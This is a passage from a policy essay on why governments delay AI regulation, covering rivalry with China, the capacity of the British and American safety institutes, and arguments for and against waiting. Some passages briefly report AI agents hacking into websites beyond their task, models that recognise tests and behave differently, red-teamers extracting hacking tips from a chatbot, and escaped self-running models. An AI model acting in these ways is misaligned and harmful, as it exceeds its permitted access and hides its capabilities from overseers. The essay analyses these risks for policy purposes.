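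Much of Europe's hesitation looks like regulatory competition. According to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness. Chatham House also notes that Britain's government pledged regulation but has concentrated on securing American investment. Many developing countries also worry that they would lose access to American or Chinese technology if they adopted strict rules.

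A state can reduce regulatory competition without its rivals' agreement by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market. Under the EU's AI Act, an American developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one, so it gains nothing by moving its headquarters. But the developer could keep its best models out of Europe, and the US government could retaliate with trade measures. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons for the EU's recent shift from safety towards competitiveness.

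### Chesterman's "tragedy"

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a 2023 essay for Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman named regulatory competition as one of three reasons why so much talk about governing AI had produced so few constraints. Power had moved from public institutions to companies, most states feared that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and global institutions were bad at solving problems that need everyone's cooperation. The tragedy, in his account, is that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those who most want regulation have the least power.

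Chesterman thought it rational for small states to hold back, since they will mostly have to follow rules that others make. He considered the EU and China large or determined enough to impose tough controls, and the EU has since passed its AI Act. The US also has a huge market, and most of the leading companies are already there, so it could probably regulate them with less risk of losing them than almost any other country would face. Fear of relocation therefore explains inaction less well in the US than in Britain. Chesterman observed that the US government acts decisively only when it sees a zero-sum arms race.

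He proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear energy peacefully in exchange for a commitment not to build weapons. He conceded that AI is much harder to define than nuclear material, and that dangerous AI may be cheap to build and easy to hide. Governments also negotiated the nuclear agency while people still felt the effects of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He feared that states would cooperate on AI only after a disaster, and Chatham House reaches a similar conclusion.

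### The China argument in Washington

After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the US was at least a year ahead, and perhaps two. In Shenzhen in November, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

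Officials can argue that regulation would hurt their country in the AI race whether it is trying to catch up or to keep its lead. The argument is convincing only if China leaves its own developers unregulated, caution would take more time than the US can spare, and nobody could verify compliance with an agreement.

China does bind its developers, through security assessments for public chatbots and rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content. Chesterman also points to the crackdown of 2020 to 2023, when Beijing broke up technology companies and accepted the loss of trillions of dollars in their share value. Chinese leaders are evidently willing to sacrifice some growth for control. However, these measures mostly serve political and economic control at home, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would slow the development of its most advanced models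 for safety.

The size of the US lead matters a lot. Suppose American and Chinese developers would otherwise advance equally fast, but an American rule slowed only the American ones by 10%. The US would lose a little over a month of its lead each year, so an 18-month lead would last 15 years and a three-month lead would last two and a half. A six-month halt would erase the three-month lead and leave the US three months behind. If Trump's estimate is right, the US can be quite cautious without losing its lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence that the US is ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks.

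Many proposed rules would probably slow AI developers by far less than 10%. Disclosure duties don't interrupt training, and a duty to protect models against theft would help the US keep its lead. There is little public evidence of how much time audits take, but the White House's Accord calls for external auditors, so the administration can hardly believe that audits will let China win the race. A defender of the administration could reply that companies can drop a voluntary audit if China catches up, whereas a statute takes years to repeal. This objection is much narrower than the claim that binding rules would lose the race, and it is a reason to write laws that officials can adjust.

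Rivalry also leads Washington to restrict American companies. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Export controls are binding and cost American chipmakers sales. The administration is therefore willing to impose expensive rules on the industry when it thinks they will help the US stay ahead.

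### What each side could check

Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for now. China cannot accept outside access to its companies' training processes and confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to copy it. The US has no incentive to accept international limits on companies that it could regulate at home.

Two states could verify a cap on computing capacity more easily than a promise to test every model thoroughly. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and Chesterman notes that inspectors can examine hardware. A very large data centre is also hard to hide from satellites. But it is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

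Imperfect checks could still be enough if the game has many rounds. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, and each state restrains itself until it catches the other racing, then races from then on. A state that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 in the first year, but 1 instead of 3 in every later year. Cheating therefore leaves a state that cares about the future worse off, provided the other side notices quickly. The threat of retaliation fails if a single successful sprint could decide the contest permanently, as people who expect a decisive superintelligence believe.

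Distrust can also reinforce itself. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026), a policy researcher describes how insecurity drives states to invest in AI, which makes their rivals insecure and prompts them to invest too. The same insecurity makes states avoid binding commitments, so agreements become weaker and reassure nobody. Reddy diagrams these plausible causes but doesn't test how strong each one is. Reddy also wrongly writes that the two most capable states walked away from the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The US and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, but China signed it.

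### The US-China dialogue

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the Washington summit later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November".

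A direct channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents could be useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate. But a channel works only if both sides know what counts as an incident and who will answer. On 10 November Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing models before release and to create a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was operating yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

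Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

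The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the formal AI dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced by early December that it took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring the talks much closer to regulation. Instead, the governments were soon arguing about trade again. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its limits on chips and remote computing to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

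The dialogue has so far placed no duty on any developer. Whether it can lead to restraint depends partly on whether the rivalry is more like a stag hunt or a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, talks help if they make each side more confident that the other will hold back, though an unwritten promise that nobody can check adds little confidence. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, even sincere talks change nothing unless they change the payoffs.

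### Harms that involve no race

Rivalry with China is a poor reason to leave most domestic harms from AI unregulated. A rule against racial discrimination by hiring software, or against chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves, would hardly slow the training of a frontier model. Congress has acted on one such harm with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

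Yet the administration has used the race with China as an argument against state AI laws in general. Colorado's original AI Act, which the Justice Department challenged, mainly concerned discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Defenders of the administration can argue that the companies competing with China often build the models behind the software used in these decisions, and that complying with fifty different laws leaves them less money for research. That may be true if many of the laws conflict. But many of the duties in Colorado's Act fell on employers and lenders that used the software and were not competing with China to build superintelligence.

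Regulatory competition can explain more of the delay. European governments worry that rules such as the EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI systems will discourage investment in all kinds of AI businesses. But an employer in Lyon can't easily avoid those rules by moving its hiring to Texas.

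## Expertise and institutional capacity inside government

An official who wants to regulate frontier models needs to understand how they work, find out what the companies know about them, and have the legal power and staff to act. People who complain that governments "don't understand AI" can mean that any of these is missing, but each has its own remedy. Hiring engineers gives a government technical knowledge, but those engineers can find out what happened during a training run at OpenAI only if the company consents or a law compels disclosure. Even an agency with excellent engineers and full access to a model can't stop its release unless a statute allows it to.

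Companies know more about their AI systems than officials do. An agency can narrow this gap by testing models itself, but good tests are expensive. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute warned that cheaper evaluations may understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). One reason is that a small number of attempts can miss a rare success. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who can afford 20 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who can afford 300 has a 95% chance. A government short of money can therefore miss a dangerous capability even when a company has handed over the model.

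### The pacing problem

Law also tends to fall behind a technology that changes quickly, which scholars call the pacing problem. The delay builds up in stages.

1. A company develops a model with a new capability, and may use it internally before outsiders know about it.
2. Officials recognise a harm, because something goes wrong or a test reveals the danger.
3. Drafters decide which systems and conduct the rule should cover, which is hard while both are changing.
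4. The legislature debates, amends and passes the rule.
5. An agency hires staff and writes detailed standards, and companies get time to comply.

Suppose a government takes one year to recognize a problem, another to draft a rule, a third to pass it and a fourth to put it into effect. If companies release a new generation of models every year, the rule will first apply to models four generations newer than the one that prompted it.

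The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them while the bill was moving through the legislature. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models started a year later, and the Commission's power to enforce them a year after that. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were central to the original proposal, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). That is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

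Procedure can cause long delays even when an expert agency already has the power to act. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles. The agency took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 comments.

But some laws take effect much faster. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, about 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed its stricter predecessor. It requires companies to publish their own safety plans, so no agency had to write technical standards first. The pacing problem is therefore worse for more demanding rules, which require officials to decide what counts as a good test or an acceptable result.

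Legislatures can reduce the delay by setting broad duties and letting an agency update the details. The US Supreme Court has made this harder. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and under its "major questions" doctrine, agencies need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great public importance. Caputo thinks the Court is right that agencies have become too hard to oversee, but argues that its remedy weakens expert government just as advanced AI increases the need for it.

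### What lawmakers know and believe

There is little good evidence of what legislators know about AI, perhaps because few politicians would agree to be tested. In 2025, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published an account of briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians and reported that very few were up to date on AI or its risks. The group was trying to persuade these parliamentarians, and it briefed only those who agreed to meet. They were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so the rest of Parliament may have known even less.

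More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects such bills in Britain and the US with growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Legislators can have that fear with or without much technical knowledge, so support for a ban is a poor measure of expertise.

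Surveys mostly measure opinions too. In *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026), the polling firm Povaddo announced the results of its own survey of 301 people who work on public policy in the US and Europe. Among the Americans, 92% supported stronger regulation of AI and 41% considered AI an existential threat to humanity. Among the Europeans, 70% supported stronger regulation. But Povaddo combined lawmakers with staffers, advocates and analysts, so these figures can't show what lawmakers alone believe.

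British technology workers doubt that their politicians understand AI. Hale's *Tech workers aren't sure MPs understand what AI actually does* reports that 64% of the technology workers in a survey by the consultancy Teneo thought the public debate about AI was poorly informed. These workers are judging MPs from outside, and people in any specialised job may say the same about those who regulate it.

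Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (2025). Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, yet a majority supported government oversight of it. People evidently don't need to understand the technology to want rules for it. Ignorance better explains why legislators struggle to choose between specific rules, or to judge a company's claim that a rule is unworkable.

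### What the British and American institutes can do

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are their governments' main evaluators of frontier models. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the evidence covers its time under the old name. The table draws on the AI Security Institute's description of itself, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

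| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British institute's staff |
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Access to models | Before release, by agreement with companies | Before and after release, by agreement with companies |
| Publication | Publishes research but keeps much of it private | Stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026 |
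| Power to delay or stop a release | None | None |

The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. Its red team, which attacks models to expose their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. The institute was the only government body outside the US to receive access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

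It is less clear how much the AI Security Institute learns about what happens inside the companies. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if the companies, which decide what to share, discuss their general methods but not the details of particular training runs.

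CAISI has less money but can also get valuable access to models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Edwards. New agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to test models in classified settings. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to listen to them. CAISI appears to have tested one of the two Anthropic models shortly before the government's June order against them, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the order.

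Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests the American centre is less productive, although classified work would not appear in those documents.

Both institutes struggle to compete for staff. The British institute pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and some of its researchers gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July that CAISI needed more resources to recruit people for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI's basic budget had been $10 million a year for three years, less than half of what the two AI campaign networks spent on the primary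 that Alex Bores lost.

In June, a House committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte, the Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The vote was unanimous. The bill would provide $20 million a year, which Transformer reports was the most a House rule allowed the committee to approve, although Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. A legal foundation would make the centre harder to abolish, but companies could still ignore its advice.

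### Capacity in a state government

Gaikwad and colleagues studied how shortages of staff and authority affect AI policy in North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council who were directly involved in its AI roadmap, five before the roadmap's release in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also read 49 policy documents from 19 states.

Several members said the roadmap's ambitions were modest partly because capacity was limited. One said that the people who would have to carry it out were overwhelmed, and that the council had paced some commitments accordingly. The council could only advise, a limit summed up in another remark: "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". One member also received more feedback from vendors than from constituents.

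The study also suggests that governments adopt the rules they already have the staff and authority to carry out. North Carolina's governor could order agencies to list the AI systems they use and set up teams to oversee them. An enforceable right to challenge an AI-assisted decision would require legislation, and a complaints process would require new staff. The state has the lists, but Gaikwad and colleagues found no AI-specific right to challenge or correct such a decision. A bill that would make developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours has not advanced since 2025.

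These are the views of nine insiders in one state, and officials may find it easier to blame a shortage of staff than a lack of political will. The council also dealt mostly with the government's own use of AI. Still, a state that struggles to handle complaints about software in its benefits offices would find it very hard to audit a frontier developer.

### Britain as a test of the explanation

Britain gave lack of knowledge as a reason for setting up its AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments could regulate AI effectively only "if they understand the technology better than they do today". If ignorance had been the main obstacle to regulation, a law on frontier AI should have become more likely as the institute grew.

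Three years later Britain has one of the world's best-funded evaluators but no such law, so expertise is clearly not sufficient. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also brings its knowledge to the top of government as the prime minister's adviser on AI. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The budget that month also included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments*). On legislation, ministers were still "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

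People who still think lack of expertise is the main obstacle could reasonably reply that finding flaws in a model is different from knowing what the law should require. If the institute can break the safeguards of every model it tests, a law requiring unbreakable safeguards would ban them all. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and more testing can only inform that decision. Britain's hope of attracting American investment, which Chatham House emphasised, may influence the decision more than the institute's findings do.

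The institute may have made a law seem less urgent. Ministers can point to it as proof that they are acting, and may worry that companies would cooperate less if Parliament imposed duties on them. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related risk in American states, where legislators might see inventories and a published plan and conclude that the government already has AI under control. They present this as a hypothesis, and the British case doesn't prove it.

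Whether expertise is necessary depends on the rule. California passed its disclosure law without an evaluator of its own, and the EU's AI Office was only a few months old when the AI Act became law. But before anyone could suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act, somebody would have to establish, probably within days, that the risk was imminent. A government without its own experts would have to rely on the model's developer or its competitors.

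### When ignorance is convenient

Officials who learn of a danger may have to act on it or explain why they haven't, so those who want to avoid a fight with the industry may prefer not to find out. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance in *The Unknowers* (2019). If it is common, governments' lack of expertise is partly a result of their reluctance to regulate, as well as a cause of inaction.

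CAISI's recent history somewhat supports this suspicion. The White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget also stayed tiny as the systems it tests became far more capable.

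But much of this can be explained in other ways. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Stopping publication leaves the public and Congress less informed, but not the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. This suggests that it wants their knowledge close at hand. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political appointees will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. If so, the problem would be secrecy and a lack of independence more than a lack of knowledge.

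Internal records could help settle the matter. If the decision to stop publishing came just after an unwelcome finding about an American model, or if officials turned down access that companies had offered for free, strategic ignorance or deliberate concealment would become much more plausible. A general security policy adopted before any such finding would make them less plausible. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the records starting in January. The administration's next budget request will also show whether it is willing to pay for the expertise that Kratsios said the centre needs.

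## Uncertainty and the case for waiting

Officials who know too little about advanced AI may sensibly wait to regulate it until they know more. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open. The argument for waiting has four premises.

1. The gravest risks are uncertain, and some of them may not exist.
2. The evidence about them will improve.
3. Rules written now may be wrong and hard to undo.
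4. If a danger proves real, action will still work later.

If all four hold, waiting is the better choice. Few experts dispute the first, but a great deal depends on the fourth.

### What waiting costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that the danger from advanced AI is real with probability 0.2 and, if real, would lead to a disaster that costs society 100. Strict rules imposed now would cost 10 and prevent the disaster. If the government waits, it learns in time whether the danger is real and acts only if it is. Late action also costs 10, but it prevents the disaster only with probability q.

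Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing in the 80% of cases where there was no danger. In the other 20%, the government pays 10 for late action, which works with probability q. If it fails, the disaster costs another 100. The average cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × (10 + 100(1 − q)), which is less than 10 only if q is greater than 0.6. If late action always works, waiting costs 2 on average, so keeping the choice open is worth 8. If late action works half the time, waiting costs 12 on average and the government should act now.

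The warning may also come too late. Suppose late action works 90% of the time after a timely warning. If a timely warning is certain, waiting costs 4. If there is a 50% chance that the warning comes too late for any action to help, the cost rises to 12, which makes waiting the worse choice even though the danger is no more likely. With these figures, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a timely warning is above 62.5%.

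The third premise changes the loss from acting now. If mistakes in an early law would be hard to repeal, that loss might be 15 instead of 10, and waiting for a certain warning would be better whenever q was above 0.35.

### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology tends to become harder to control as people learn more about its harms. Society can easily change a new technology, but it can't foresee the harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

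Collingridge's dilemma gives no general reason to regulate early, because regulators can misjudge which harms will matter. When cars were new, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, so it would have written the wrong law. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken. For AI, this favours laws that expire unless the legislature renews them.

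The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, described a similar "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was mainly concerned with technologies becoming entrenched, whereas the evidence dilemma arises more from the speed of AI development, since AI may gain dangerous capabilities before researchers can study them.

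One response is to decide in advance what to do if certain evidence appears. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many contain such "if-then" commitments. For example, a developer promises stronger security and closer monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers strengthened their safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. So companies don't always wait for conclusive evidence. But their frameworks rarely quantify how much risk is acceptable, and no standard external audit checks whether they keep their promises.

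A government could put if-then rules into law. These would burden developers little if the evidence never appears. It could also require developers to provide evidence of safety before release, an approach that the *International AI Safety Report* also describes. Uncertainty about a model's safety would then delay its release instead of delaying safeguards. This requirement would be a much heavier burden, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe.

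The second premise, that evidence will improve, is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test before release may miss a dangerous capability. They also find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems. More time will not fix this if companies can keep their results private, so a government that rejects disclosure requirements for lack of evidence makes that evidence harder to get.

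### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Option value can also favour restricting a technology early. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Waiting in this model means using the technology slowly while people learn about it, whereas governments that wait usually let companies proceed in the meantime.

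The model makes these main assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy can use an old, safe technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster.
- The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. Each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming.
- After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.
- The damage is proportional to the new technology's capabilities.
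- People learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology.

A sector should adopt the new technology once a year's gain from using it exceeds the expected loss from being trapped with it. In the numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and a sector using the technology at that point has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The chance that a disaster traps a given sector in the first year is therefore about 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. This chance is small, but the loss can be permanent, and the annual damage is between one and five times what the sector produces. Even after 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still coming has fallen only to about 8%.

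The best course is to start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the capabilities. At the model's 4% discount rate, an annual loss that starts at $1 and grows by 2.6% a year is equivalent to losing about $71 today, while one that grows by 3.8% is equivalent to losing $500. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also come later, so a short delay gives up relatively little. This result holds only if the potential damage is large. If it is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

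In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this if officials could set a separate rate for each sector. If they could not, they could still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough.

The estimates of 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. The large difference between $71 and $500 shows how sensitive the model is to the growth rate, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values they use. They also point out that early use may help people discover how to use a technology safely, which could justify trying it in a few sectors first. The model is about adoption, so it has little bearing on the risk that a frontier AI system causes a disaster before any sector has adopted it. But the model does show that someone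 who takes irreversible harm seriously can't simply assume that uncertainty favours leaving companies alone.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case against drastic early action in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. Better AI methods have large effects only after companies turn them into products and organisations change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. If AI follows the same course, governments will have time to notice most harms and respond, so acting late will usually work.

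Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to putting a probability of 0.2 into a calculation like the one above. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, so estimates of its probability vary by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

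Astronomers knew the date of the possible impact, so they knew how long they could safely keep measuring. But nobody knows when a dangerous AI system might arrive, or whether research will answer the question first.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Kapoor and Narayanan (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), cites US encryption policy to support the claim that early rules may be mistaken. The government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, because criminals might use encryption to hide. Courts and later executive decisions removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case is good evidence that governments can misjudge a new technology, but weaker evidence that early mistakes are permanent, because these rules were undone.

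They mainly argue against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI through licences or bans on publishing model weights. They expect such limits to become harsher and less effective as training gets cheaper, and to concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals find flaws in their software, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

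One reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first and later stop resembling those of earlier technologies. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the case for waiting does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. It therefore can't justify inaction on AI in general.

### "The Closing Window"

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) challenges the fourth premise by asking how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The restraint he has in mind is an international ban on training AI with more than a certain amount of computation. States would gather AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict research that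 makes the limit easier to evade, and check each other's compliance.

Barnett describes 15 pathways, in four groups, that would make this much harder. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they can't track new production | Developers find ways to fool the monitoring |
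| Training limits | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods need less training | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; a model that can run without human help gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; enforcement is weak |

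The third group is the most worrying because training is much easier to control than use. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

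As algorithms become more efficient, American laws that use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold will, over time, fail to cover increasingly capable models unless legislators lower it. Estimates of how fast more efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the lowest rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need less than 1/200 of that in five years. At the highest rate, the same reduction would take less than two years.

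Barnett admits he can't identify the points of no return beforehand. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a developer trains a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, but the same ignorance makes his claim hard to test, since he can't show how soon it will be too late to act. His reversibility ratings are also judgements, and a change that would be almost impossible to reverse isn't necessarily likely.

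Both sides accept that cheaper training will make it harder to control who can build powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't rely on such control, but Barnett concludes that they should secure it before they lose the chance. The dispute depends on whether resilience could cope with the most dangerous systems. Better defences should work well against criminals whose AI tools are no better than the defenders', but would help much less against a system that could outwit the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, long before systems reach that point, people will shut down and redesign those that misbehave in small ways. If they are wrong, their policies leave governments with few ways to stop a system that can outwit them.

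### Forecasts that support either course

Experts' forecasts from 2026 don't settle how much time governments have. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), explains why such different forecasts can start from the same trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make it about three times as effective. Together, these multiply to roughly tenfold growth a year, or a thousandfold in three years.

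It is much less clear what that growth would achieve. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much computation as the last, a thousandfold increase in computation yields three steps. If capability instead grows in proportion to computation, it also grows a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues think AI could far exceed human abilities, but that current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade.

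They add that a mean or median forecast may be of little help in making decisions. Suppose half of all experts expect transformative AI in three years and the other half expect it in 30. The average is 16.5 years, which none of them expects. A government that planned for that date would be far too late if the first group were right, and could have waited much longer if the second group were.

Disagreement over the size of the danger matters just as much. The table uses the original invented figures, again on the assumption that the warning comes in time.

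| Probability that the danger is real | Waiting is better if late action works |
|---|---|
| 5% | At any success rate |
| 10% | More than 10% of the time |
| 20% | More than 60% of the time |
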